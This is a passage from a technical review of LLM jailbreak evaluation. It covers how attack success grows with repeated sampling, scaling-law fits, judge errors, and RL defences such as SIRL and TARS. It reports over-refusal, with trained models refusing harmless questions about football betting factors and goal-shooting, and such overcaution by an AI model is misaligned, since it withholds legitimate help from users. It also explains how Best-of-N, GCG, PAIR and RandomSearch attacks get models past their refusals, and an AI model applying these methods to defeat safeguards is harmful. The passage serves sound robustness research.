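More variety helped the attacker only up to a point. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the selection method's ASR peaked at a temperature of 1 and declined at higher temperatures. Hajra and colleagues suggest that the answers became too random to be harmful, although they didn't test this explanation separately. They have more direct evidence that answers got worse under diverse beam search, a method that penalises parallel answers for using the same tokens. On Llama-2-7B, raising the penalty from 1 to 64 reduced ASR from 0.22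 to 0.14 and the average number of non-empty answers, out of 64, from 22 to 11.

An attacker can also vary the request instead of relying on the model to vary its answers. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the text of each request before every attempt, up to 10,000 times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on every text model, by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). When they repeated the unchanged requests at a temperature of 0, ASR was only slightly higher after 500 attempts than after one.

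Output diversity matters most when the attacker keeps sending the same prompt. Reducing diversity protects much less against an attacker who changes the prompt each time, because even a small change may make a harmful answer the most likely one.

### Why ASR@1 cannot rank models

Three hypothetical models each have an ASR@1 of 5%. For the uniform model, every request has ρ = 5%. The all-or-nothing model always answers 5% of the harmful requests and never answers the others. For the mixed model, ρ varies between requests according to a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, which has a mean of 5% but puts most requests well below that and a few well above it.

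| | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Mixed | 5% | 31% | 71% | 90% |
| All-or-nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these models, even though after a hundred attempts one has failed on almost every request and another on only one in twenty. If a model gives the same answer every time, each request has a ρ of either 0 or 1. Comparing such a model with a more varied one on ASR@1 leaves out the risk described in the tail argument.

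The ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows. A model with ρ = 1% on every request has an ASR@1 of 1%, so it looks five times safer than the all-or-nothing model. But it is less safe from the sixth attempt onwards, and by the hundredth it has failed on 63% of requests.

For a given average ρ, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same ρ, because each additional attempt adds less to a request's chance of failure than the one before. Putting the average ρ into 1 − (1−ρ)^N therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@N, and the true figure can be far lower.

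Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Random changes to the text succeeded less often than a model trained to write attacks when each had one attempt per request, but more often when each had 15. With a thousand attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

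The right N for a comparison depends on how many answers an attacker can sample. A service that suspends users after a few harmful requests can reasonably focus on small N. If anyone can download the model's weights, only the attacker's budget limits the number of samples.

### Estimating ASR@N

If a researcher has sampled M answers to a request and k of them are harmful, the chance that N answers drawn at random from this set include a harmful one is exactly

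1 − C(M−k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers out of M, and C(M−k, N) is the number of ways to choose all N from the harmless ones. With M = 100, k = 3 and N = 10, the chance that at least one chosen answer is harmful is 27%. Averaging this chance over all requests gives an estimate of ASR@N. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator with 100 answers per request.

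The estimator needs M to be at least as large as N. For larger N, substituting k/M for ρ in 1 − (1−ρ)^N fails when harmful answers are rare. If a request has ρ = 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that a hundred samples contain no harmful answer. The formula then gives a zero probability of failure for any N, although the true probability of at least one failure in a thousand attempts is 99.3%.

Feng and colleagues deal with this by estimating how ρ varies across requests. They assume that it follows a Beta(α, β) distribution and find the values of α and β that make the observed counts of harmful answers most likely. This is a Beta–Binomial model, because the count for each request is binomial once ρ is fixed. A request with no harmful answers in a hundred then counts as evidence that its ρ is small, not that it is zero. Under the fitted distribution,

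ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. This is the formula behind the mixed model's 71%. For large N it simplifies to approximately

1 − N^(−α) · Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)

The share of requests that have not yet failed therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Feng and colleagues get their best results by starting from the ASR they measured at n attempts and using only α to extrapolate:

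ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

For the mixed model, α is 0.5 and ASR@100 is 71%, so the formula predicts an ASR@1000 of 91%. The exact value is 90%.

They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From a hundred attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The shortcut's estimates were off by an average of 12.04 points and were almost always too low.

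Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although they say the opposite. Starting from an ASR@100 of 71%, an attacker would need about 580 attempts to reach 95% if α were 1, and about 3,400 if α were 0.5. A small α means that many requests have a ρ close to zero, and those requests take many attempts to jailbreak the model.

The Beta assumption can also distort comparisons between models of different diversity. A Beta distribution never gives any share of requests a ρ of exactly zero, so the fitted curve always approaches 100%. That is wrong for the all-or-nothing model, and it would be wrong for a model whose decoding settings discard every token that could begin a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues used attacks that generate a new prompt for each attempt, which makes a ρ of exactly zero less likely.

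### Does ASR@N follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the power law

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

Once ASR is close to 1, the left side is approximately the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. With b = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of attempts would halve that share. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text models predicted ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But GPT-4o's ASR rose somewhat faster than a power law would predict, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR.

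The Beta model is one possible explanation for the power law, since α plays the same role as b at large N. Other researchers think the curve has a different shape.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it depends on the strength of the attack. With a weak attack or none, some requests have a ρ arbitrarily close to zero. These are the last to fail, and they produce a power law. A strong attack raises ρ above some minimum for even the safest requests. Each attempt then removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining requests, which adds an exponential factor:

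1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

Here μ is zero if the minimum is zero. In the experiments, the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack deviated substantially from a power law, while those for the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both accounts. Its five-parameter model implies that ρ is approximately log-normally distributed across requests, with fewer values extremely close to zero than in a Beta distribution. Under this distribution, the exponent is not fixed. In an attack on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 after several hundred attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

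Biroli attributes the exponential factor to the size of the benchmark. In any finite set of requests that can all fail, one is the hardest. If its ρ is 1% and the set has 400 requests, then once all the others have failed, the remaining share is 0.99^N / 400, which declines exponentially with N. Biroli checked this on random subsets of the requests. The switch to exponential decline came at larger N in larger subsets, as one would expect if the benchmark caused it and not the model.

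This is persuasive for Biroli's own data, most of which came from adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt. It doesn't settle the question for Halder and colleagues' experiments, which used attacks optimised against the model. Biroli says the theory does not cover such attacks, and they could raise the minimum ρ in the way Halder and colleagues describe.

Biroli's model also made better forecasts. Fitted to at most 100 modified versions of each request and tested on up to 10,000, it was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in predicting the share of unbroken requests on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. The difference matters less than it sounds for a weak model, because both methods predict that almost every request will be broken after 10,000 versions. It could be important for a model with a much smaller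 ρ, where a researcher has the resources to observe only the start of the curve.

Biroli's model is the only one of these theories that includes temperature explicitly. For a given version of a request, the probability of a harmful answer is

p(T) = exp(−c − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. The number c measures resistance that doesn't depend on temperature and is a property of the request, while h measures resistance that a higher temperature can overcome and differs between versions of the request. If c is known, a measurement at T = 1 is enough to predict p at another temperature:

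p(T) = exp(−c(1 − 1/T)) · p(1)^(1/T)

If p is 1% at T = 1 and c is 2, close to the average Biroli estimated for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the formula predicts that p will be 0.07% at T = 0.5 and 3.7% at T = 2. If c were zero, so that all the resistance depended on temperature, the predictions would be 0.01% and 10%. Biroli measured ASR at four new temperatures and found that including c reduced the prediction error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

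However, the formula can't hold at every temperature. It predicts that harmful answers disappear as T approaches 0, but Hughes and colleagues' attack still worked at T = 0, so robustness at that temperature has to be measured directly.

### Judge errors in varied answers

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2-7B. They sampled 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, their software's default, and applied three judges. The first counts an answer as a success if it finds no refusal phrases. The second is a fine-tuned classifier. The third and strictest is Qwen3-30B, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is and gives refusals zero.

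| Judge | ASR with 1 answer | ASR with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |

An informal manual check found that the model gave a harmful answer to about 42% of the requests when sampled 100 times, although it had refused all of them when asked once. Most of the effect that the strictest judge found therefore seems to be real. But the choice of judge changed the result by 50 percentage points, compared with at most 2.3 points in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of judges. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

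Repeated sampling magnifies a judge's mistakes just as it does a model's. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers to the same request 39.5% of the time. With 100 answers, the figure is 63%.

These errors could create a false link between diversity and vulnerability. For example, two models that refuse every harmful request both have ρ = 0. If one model always gives the same refusal to a given request, a consistent judge makes the same decision about it every time. With a judge that has a 1% error rate, this model's measured ASR would be about 1% at any N. If the other model words every refusal differently, the judge has a hundred separate chances to make a mistake, and the measured ASR@100 could be 63%. A researcher would conclude that the more varied model is far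 easier to jailbreak, even though neither model gave a harmful answer.

Error rates above 1% do occur. On the same set of answers, Biroli found that the classifier Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier 0.3%. Human reviewers who didn't know the classifiers' verdicts agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. Granite was therefore wrongly flagging almost 4% of all answers. (Biroli repeated the main forecasts with the stricter labels, and they remained more accurate than the Beta model's.)

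Judges can also agree that an answer is harmful even when it is of little use to an attacker. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an attack on a defended Llama-3.1-8B obtained at least one harmful answer for 67 of 100 requests, but it obtained an answer with specific, usable details for only 24 of them.

False alarms sometimes lower ASR instead. Hughes and colleagues stopped making attempts on a request once the judge flagged an answer, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. If the flag was wrong, the request counted as a failure for the attacker, although more attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why ASR appeared to level off for some models. Sampling all N answers before judging any of them avoids the problem.

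### Settings for a fair comparison

To test whether RL has made a model more robust by changing its diversity, researchers have to compare it with another model under the same conditions, starting with the decoding settings. Both models need the same temperature and top-p, preferably at several temperatures, including 0. Training that lowers a model's entropy can have much the same effect as lowering its temperature. If lowering the more diverse model's temperature gives it the same ASR@100 as the other model, the training has provided little protection that a decoding setting could not. For models with public weights, the temperature that gives the highest ASR also matters, since the attacker can choose it.

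The number of attempts has to match too, and a curve over several values of N is more informative than a single point. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. One attack led by 32 percentage points in the original set-up, but trailed by 50 after they changed the number of answers and the way the attack searched for prompts. They recommend testing unmodified requests with the same number of answers as the attack. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much of the attack's success comes from asking repeatedly.

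The N answers should also come from N separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that they had been sending an identical prompt a hundred times to a model at a temperature of 0, so they had in effect recorded one attempt a hundred times. They now report the number of distinct answers divided by N, which was between 0.97 and 1 in their main experiments after they raised the temperature. A low value isn't always an error, since a model with a single stock refusal will also produce one, and that result is worth reporting in a study of diversity.

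The same judge should score both models, with the same threshold for harm. Researchers need to measure its error rate on answers like those in the experiment, because a judge that works well on stock refusals may do worse on unusual ones. People should check a sample of the answers it passes as well as those it flags. Researchers should also report how many answers are coherent and address the request. If a model produces nonsense at high temperatures, a strict judge may score it as safe, while a judge that only checks for refusal phrases may score it as unsafe.

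Over-refusal also needs measuring, with the same decoding settings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure it for the defences they studied. Testing each request only once is misleading here too. Suppose two models both refuse harmless requests 20% of the time. The first refuses at random on each attempt, so a user who asks twice will get an answer 96% of the time. The second always refuses the same fifth of requests, so asking again never helps.

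## Rewarding low entropy: the SIRL experiment

Shen and colleagues tested the link between entropy and jailbreaks directly in a paper published in October 2025 and accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference. Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), rewards a model only for low response entropy. This reward made the models much harder to jailbreak, and a control that rewarded high entropy made them easier to jailbreak. Both rewards also changed how often the models refused, so although the results appear to strongly support the tail argument, it's unclear how much of the effect was due to entropy itself.

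### The entropy gap

The idea for SIRL came from a comparison of safe and harmful answers. Shen and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and calculated the average response entropy of each kind of answer:

| Model | Safe answers | Harmful answers | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.58 |
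| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.83 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. These effects are mostly large, but the entropies of harmful and safe answers still overlap a lot. If both were normally distributed with the same spread, a random harmful answer would have higher entropy than a random safe one 76% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 66% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 50% by chance.

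Shen and colleagues explain the gap by the way models learn to refuse. Safety training repeats a limited set of refusal templates, so the model becomes very sure of their wording, while a jailbreak pushes it towards text it has practised less. They also compared individual words. Refusal words like "cannot" and "illegal" had the lowest entropy, compliance words like "Sure" and "steps" had the highest, and general vocabulary fell in between. (The categories are rough. "Help" and "assist" count as compliance words, although they are common in refusals.)

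They conclude that aligned models "know" when to refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals use stock phrases, which are easier to predict than long, open-ended text on any subject. Comparing harmful answers with ordinary answers to similar but harmless requests would help separate these explanations, but the table covers only safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks. SIRL could work under either explanation, because it only needs refusals to have lower entropy than the alternatives.

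### How the training works

The prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. SIRL ignores the dataset's answers and safety labels. For each prompt, the model samples four answers at a temperature of 1, and each answer i receives the reward

r_i = −H̄_i

where H̄_i is its response entropy. GRPO therefore makes the answers with below-average entropy more likely, subject to a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The reported models had 30 updates with a batch size of 512, which comes to about 15,000 prompts.

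Suppose a group contains three refusals with entropies of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55, and a harmful answer with an entropy of 1.16. The refusals' advantages are +0.79, +0.62 and +0.30, and the harmful answer's is −1.70. The update makes the harmful answer less likely without a judge checking whether it was harmful.

SIRL differs most from ordinary safety training when all four answers are refusals. Ordinary training that gave every refusal a reward of 1 would give them all an advantage of zero. With SIRL, refusals with entropies of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.60 have advantages of +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, so the model keeps learning, but it learns to prefer its most predictable refusal. If all four answers were harmful, the same calculation would favour the most predictable harmful one.

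SIRL doesn't need exploration to produce a training signal. Even when harmful answers are too rare to appear in most groups, it can keep concentrating probability on a few refusals. That probability comes from other answers, possibly including the rare harmful ones.

### Results against fixed attacks

Shen and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with 20 attack methods and compared SIRL with three other kinds of training. The average DSRs were:

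| Model | Original | SFT | RLHF | DPO | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6% | 86.1% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 87.9% | 93.0% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 99.9% |

SIRL did best on all four models. The size of the entropy gap did not predict the improvement, since Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gap and gained the most. Four models are weak evidence, but this result suggests that a modest gap is enough for SIRL to help.

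SIRL resists jailbreaks slightly better than DPO. Assuming one answer for each of the 2,000 combinations of request and attack, about 18 attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B trained with SIRL and 36 against the same model trained with DPO, compared with 314 against the original model. SIRL has a clearer advantage in general ability. On AlpacaEval, where the original model scores 50% by definition, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.9% after SIRL and 31.7% after DPO.

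Averaging over 20 attacks also gives a lot of weight to weak ones. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation software used in these tests and applies 19 attacks to 49 models. The strongest attack, RandomSearch, had an average ASR of 24%, and the next two had 15% and 13%. RandomSearch was also the hardest attack for SIRL on Qwen2.5-7B. The DSR against it was a little over 90%, up from 37% for the original model, compared with over 99% against each of the other 19 attacks.

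### Adaptive attacks

Shen and colleagues generated the prompts for the main comparison in advance with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same ones on every model. An attacker with access to the trained model could adapt the prompts to it, so the researchers also ran three attack methods directly against each model: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to optimise a string of text; PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request; and RandomSearch, which makes random changes and keeps those that help.

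SIRL held up well against GCG, with a DSR of 100% on the Llama models and 94–97% on the Qwen models. Against PAIR, the DSR ranged from 89% to 100%. Against RandomSearch, it was 100% on the Llama models but only 71–89% on the Qwen models.

The original abstract gives a DSR of at least 89% against attacks, including adaptive ones, which is inconsistent with the 71%. In the version on the ICLR website, Shen and colleagues refer to "automated attacks" instead.

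Low entropy does not reliably prevent this kind of attack, because Hughes and colleagues still jailbroke models at a temperature of 0 by changing the prompt.

### Reversing the reward

To check that low entropy was responsible for the improvement, Shen and colleagues trained two of the models with other rewards:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: DSR | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B: DSR | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH-500 |
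|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.3% | 49.0% | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 45.3% | 76.3% | 56.2% |
| Random | 85.2% | 48.6% | 84.9% | 60.7% |
| Low perplexity | 98.7% | 50.8% | 97.6% | 65.5% |
| Low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1% | 51.2% | 98.7% | 66.4% |

Random rewards, a useful control, had almost no effect on DSR, so running GRPO on these prompts isn't enough by itself to make a model safer. Rewarding low perplexity worked nearly as well as rewarding low entropy, but this is almost the same test because the two measures usually rise and fall together. Perplexity depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, while entropy averages over all the tokens it could have chosen.

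The high-entropy run, the most relevant to the debate about diversity, reduced DSR by 12.2 percentage points on Llama and 8.4 on Qwen, which is consistent with the tail argument. It did not test the exploration argument, because no reward penalised the harmful answers. A developer who wanted more exploration would instead add an entropy bonus to a safety reward. The calculation of the optimum showed that this can also leave ρ too high.

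The high-entropy reward also damaged the models' general ability. Their math scores fell, and Llama's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval dropped from 59.1% to 54.9%. This general decline might explain why the models became less safe. The random rewards provide some evidence against this, since they lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score by 5.6 points without lowering its DSR. But the high-entropy reward lowered that score by 10.1 points, and a loss that large could have affected refusals too.

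The judge may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues used both language-model judges and a refusal-phrase rule. The rule counts incoherent text and unusually worded refusals as successful attacks, and a reward for high entropy encourages both kinds of output. In *PandaGuard*, the rule barely agreed with the language-model judges (Cohen's kappa of 0.071 to 0.126, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

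This can't explain SIRL's success, because SIRL came first under all three judges that Shen and colleagues compared. But they give only one DSR per model for the high-entropy run and don't say which judge they used. Some of the apparent 12-point fall could come from refusals that the rule missed.

### Entropy or refusals?

The more basic difficulty is that refusals already have lower entropy than harmful answers, so rewarding low entropy selects for refusals and rewarding high entropy selects against them. Either reward could therefore change a model's safety even if the entropy of its outputs had no effect on safety.

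For Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy can change with DSR even if the model's confidence in each type of answer stays the same. Suppose that every successful defence is a refusal with an entropy of 0.477 and every failure is a harmful answer with an entropy of 1.161. Raising DSR from 84.3% to 99.1% would then lower average entropy from 0.58 to 0.48, while lowering DSR to 72.1% would raise average entropy to 0.67.

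A better test would change entropy while holding the refusal rate constant. For example, researchers could train two models to refuse equally often, rewarding one for predictable refusals and the other for varied ones, and then attack both. Shen and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

DPO's results also make it hard to attribute all of the improvement to entropy. DPO raised DSR to between 96.0% and 98.2% without exploration or a reward for low entropy, so rewarding low entropy isn't necessary for a high DSR. DPO may still have lowered entropy as a side effect, but Shen and colleagues report how entropy changed during training only for SIRL and RLHF. Entropy fell more gradually under RLHF than under SIRL, and DSR improved less. That fits their view that confidence drives safety, but it also fits the view that RLHF taught the models fewer refusals in the same number of updates.

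They also don't measure output diversity directly, for instance with distinct-n or semantic entropy. Response entropy is an imperfect substitute, as the earlier example of "Sorry" and "Sure" showed. The paper's six sample answers from Llama-3.2-3B suggest that refusals became uniform, since all six begin with "I can't" or "I cannot" and end by offering other help. But these are selected answers to six different prompts, so they can't show how much the answers to any one prompt vary.

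### How many answers per attack?

SIRL would be a good test of the tail argument if the researchers sampled many answers to each attack prompt, but the appendix does not state how many they sampled in the safety tests, or at what temperature. It gives these settings only for training (four answers per prompt at a temperature of 1). *PandaGuard* says only that models small enough to run locally used the default settings of vLLM, the software that generated the answers.

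If the tests used one answer per attack at an ordinary temperature, the average ρ on Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.9% after SIRL and 1.8% after DPO. The ASR after 100 attempts could then be anywhere from 0.9% to 60% for SIRL and from 1.8% to 84% for DPO, depending on how ρ varies between prompts. These ranges overlap too much to show which model would better resist an attacker who keeps trying. If the temperature was 0, the tests would have missed rare harmful answers.

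SIRL might do especially well here because it pushes the model towards one predictable answer per prompt. The model could then behave like the all-or-nothing model described earlier, whose ASR doesn't increase with more attempts. Testing this would require measuring ASR@N, ideally with the original models at a lower temperature for comparison.

It is also unclear what counts as a successful defence. The language-model judges score answers from 1 to 10. According to Shen and colleagues, only a score below 5 is a successful defence, but they instructed the judges to count only a 10 as a jailbreak. *PandaGuard* also requires a 10 for a jailbreak. Under that rule, answers scoring from 5 to 9 would count as successful defences, which could hide many partially harmful answers.

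### When safety becomes over-refusal

The strength of the KL penalty, β, affects both SIRL's DSR and the model's general ability. With β = 0.0001, DSR reached 99.7%, but the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 5.6 points and HumanEval fell by 3.7. Shen and colleagues think the model was overfitting to refusals. With β = 0.001, DSR was 99.1% and general ability held up. DSR was 98.3% with β = 0.005, which gave the best general scores, and 93.6% with β = 0.01.

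The formula for the optimum implies that even β = 0.01 is far too weak to preserve harmful answers against an entropy gap like Llama's. The lower DSR at that setting therefore probably reflects how far the model moved in 30 updates. If so, the penalty and stopping early have much the same effect.

Stopping training early is important. In all four models, scores on AMC mathematics problems rose and then declined as training continued, partly because the models began to refuse some harmless questions. Shen and colleagues found the best balance after 20 to 30 updates and warn that reducing entropy too far can cause over-refusal.

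However, they did not use a benchmark designed to measure over-refusal. Their general tests consist mostly of mathematics, coding, reasoning and ordinary conversation, which give a model few reasons to refuse, so it isn't clear how much of SIRL's DSR comes from recognising harmful requests and how much from refusing anything suspicious.

In one published example, an attack prompt asks for insider tips on illegal football betting, supposedly for a story. The original model suggests factors such as player injuries and changes of coach, while the SIRL model refuses. The refusal counts as a successful defence, although a football fan would already know most of what it withholds.

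### Dependence on the starting model

SIRL distinguishes refusals from harmful answers only by their entropy, so it depends on the model already being more confident when it refuses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for learning from low entropy: the starting model must already give good answers some of the time, and its confidence must be related to correctness on the tasks it is trained on. For safety, the model must already refuse some harmful requests, and its refusals must usually have lower entropy than its harmful answers.

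In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that come from the model's own outputs. They proved that if training rewards the most common answer in a sample, and that answer stays the most common throughout, the model converges on it whether it is right or wrong. They extended the analysis to entropy rewards, which also sharpen the model's existing preferences.

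Their experiments used mathematics problems. In one, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for low entropy. On three of the problems, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its original answer.

If safety works the same way, SIRL would strengthen refusals in a model that mostly refuses and harmful answers in a model that confidently complies. All four of Shen and colleagues' models had already received safety training, so their results show that SIRL can improve an existing tendency to refuse but give no reason to expect that it could create one. Using SIRL on a model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests might even be dangerous.

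He et al. also trained the model on six individual problems for which the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to correct. So a reward that reinforces some mistakes can still help elsewhere, and SIRL might still work if the model is confidently harmful on a few prompts.

When He and colleagues trained on a full dataset, rewards based on confidence or agreement improved accuracy at first, then reduced it. Careful tuning only delayed the decline, which came after about 1,000 updates with the most stable settings. Models trained on entropy rewards learned to repeat text, because repetition is predictable and so lowers average entropy. SIRL's 30 updates may have been too few to cause these problems, but a developer who trained for longer to remove the last harmful answers could encounter them.

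## Two RL recipes for safer reasoning models

SIRL rewards low entropy without checking whether an answer is safe. In two other studies from 2025, researchers rewarded safety more directly and used reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Kim and colleagues credit part of their success to starting with a model that gives varied outputs. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found that RL left their model with low entropy on harmful requests. These findings could both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because they concern different stages of training.

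### What there is to explore

A refusal like "I can't help with that" is a few words long, so little can vary except the wording. The thinking that comes before it, called the chain of thought, can run to hundreds of words. The model may restate the request, consider why someone would ask for it, notice a problem and change direction.

If z is the reasoning, a prompt's unsafe probability is

ρ = Σ π(z) · ρ(z)

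where π(z) is the probability that the model writes z, and ρ(z) is the chance that the answer after it is harmful. Suppose someone presents a harmful request as research for a novel. In 10% of samples the reasoning accepts the story, and half of the answers that follow are harmful. In the other 90% the reasoning recognises the problem, and 1% of the answers are harmful. Then ρ is 5.9%, and most of it comes from reasoning that accepted the story. RL can reduce ρ by making such reasoning rarer, or by teaching the model to refuse even after it.

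If the reward depends on the final answer alone, varied reasoning gives GRPO more to learn from only when it leads to answers with different rewards. Eight different trains of thought that all end in a refusal get the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

### The TARS recipe

Kim and colleagues published their method, Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS), at NeurIPS 2025. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and taught it to reason in a short warm-up round of SFT. For examples, they used about 3,600 responses that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 1,000 harmful prompts. They did not require these responses to be perfectly safe, because RL would deal with safety later. They used a low learning rate and stopped after three passes through the data so that the model's samples would stay varied.

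The RL stage used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.001. Each run had 2,000 prompts, 10% to 90% of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts came from automated attacks on the warmed-up model. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half were ambiguous requests that look dangerous but aren't.

For harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API scores the final answer in several categories of harm. If h is the highest of these scores, the reward is

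r = 1 if h < 0.1, and 1 − h otherwise

For harmless prompts, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task. A response in the wrong format gets zero in both cases.

Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 to give the model more freedom to explore. A blunt refusal and a careful, safe explanation can both earn the full reward, so training does not push the model towards either. But if every answer in a group scores below 0.1, the group provides no safety signal. Helpfulness scores vary continuously, so almost every group of answers to a harmless prompt provides some signal. As the model becomes safer, a growing share of its learning should therefore come from the harmless prompts.

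Those prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model would not even explain how to shoot a goal in football. If the warm-up data included empty chains of thought, RL could reinforce them until the model stopped reasoning. A safety score would not reveal this loss of variety, because the model still refuses harmful requests.

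### Attacks and over-refusal

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that used the same prompts and a similar amount of computation: more SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses, a version of DPO, and RL without reasoning. They measured average DSR on HarmBench against four attacks, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

TARS had the best trade-off between the two. RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning, and raising the share of harmful prompts did little for the safety of the SFT and DPO models. SFT did not catch up when Kim and colleagues trained on the best eight of 16 sampled responses or trained for longer. TARS also did slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers.

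They give more detail for two of the attacks, using models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts:

| | TARS | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses with completed reasoning | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: DSR for those responses | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| PAIR: responses with completed reasoning | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: DSR for those responses | 94.5% | 73.0% |

The goal of GCG in this study was to make the model start a harmful answer where its reasoning should be. The attack disrupted the format of TARS's responses more often than SFT's. When the format was disrupted, TARS still had a higher DSR, at 83.8% compared with 78.9% for SFT. Combining the figures gives an overall DSR against GCG of about 90% for TARS and 82% for SFT.

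Some of these defences counted as successes only because the judge read just the final answer. In one example, the model wrote harmful instructions in place of its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. Such a response would be safe in practice only if users couldn't see the reasoning.

### Did the warm-up increase exploration?

Kim and colleagues argue that a heavier warm-up makes the model too confident before RL starts, which limits exploration. To test this, they ran RL after three different warm-ups. As a measure of diversity, they sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt and recorded the best reward:

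| Warm-up | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest (learning rate 0.00001) | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| TARS (0.00003) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Heaviest (0.0001, twice as many passes) | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

The TARS warm-up had the highest best-of-8 score and led to the best trade-off after RL, but these results don't show that it produced the most varied model. Best-of-8 depends on quality as well as variety, so a model that gave the same excellent answer eight times would score very well. The gap between the best and average scores is arguably a better measure of variety, and it was smallest for TARS. But quality affects that gap too, because rewards can't exceed 1 and a better model has less room above its average.

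The order of the results also fits poorly with the idea that a lighter warm-up helped by preserving exploration. The lightest warm-up should then have done best, but it led to the worst trade-off of the three. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting model as undertrained. The middle setting may have done best simply because it taught the model enough without overfitting.

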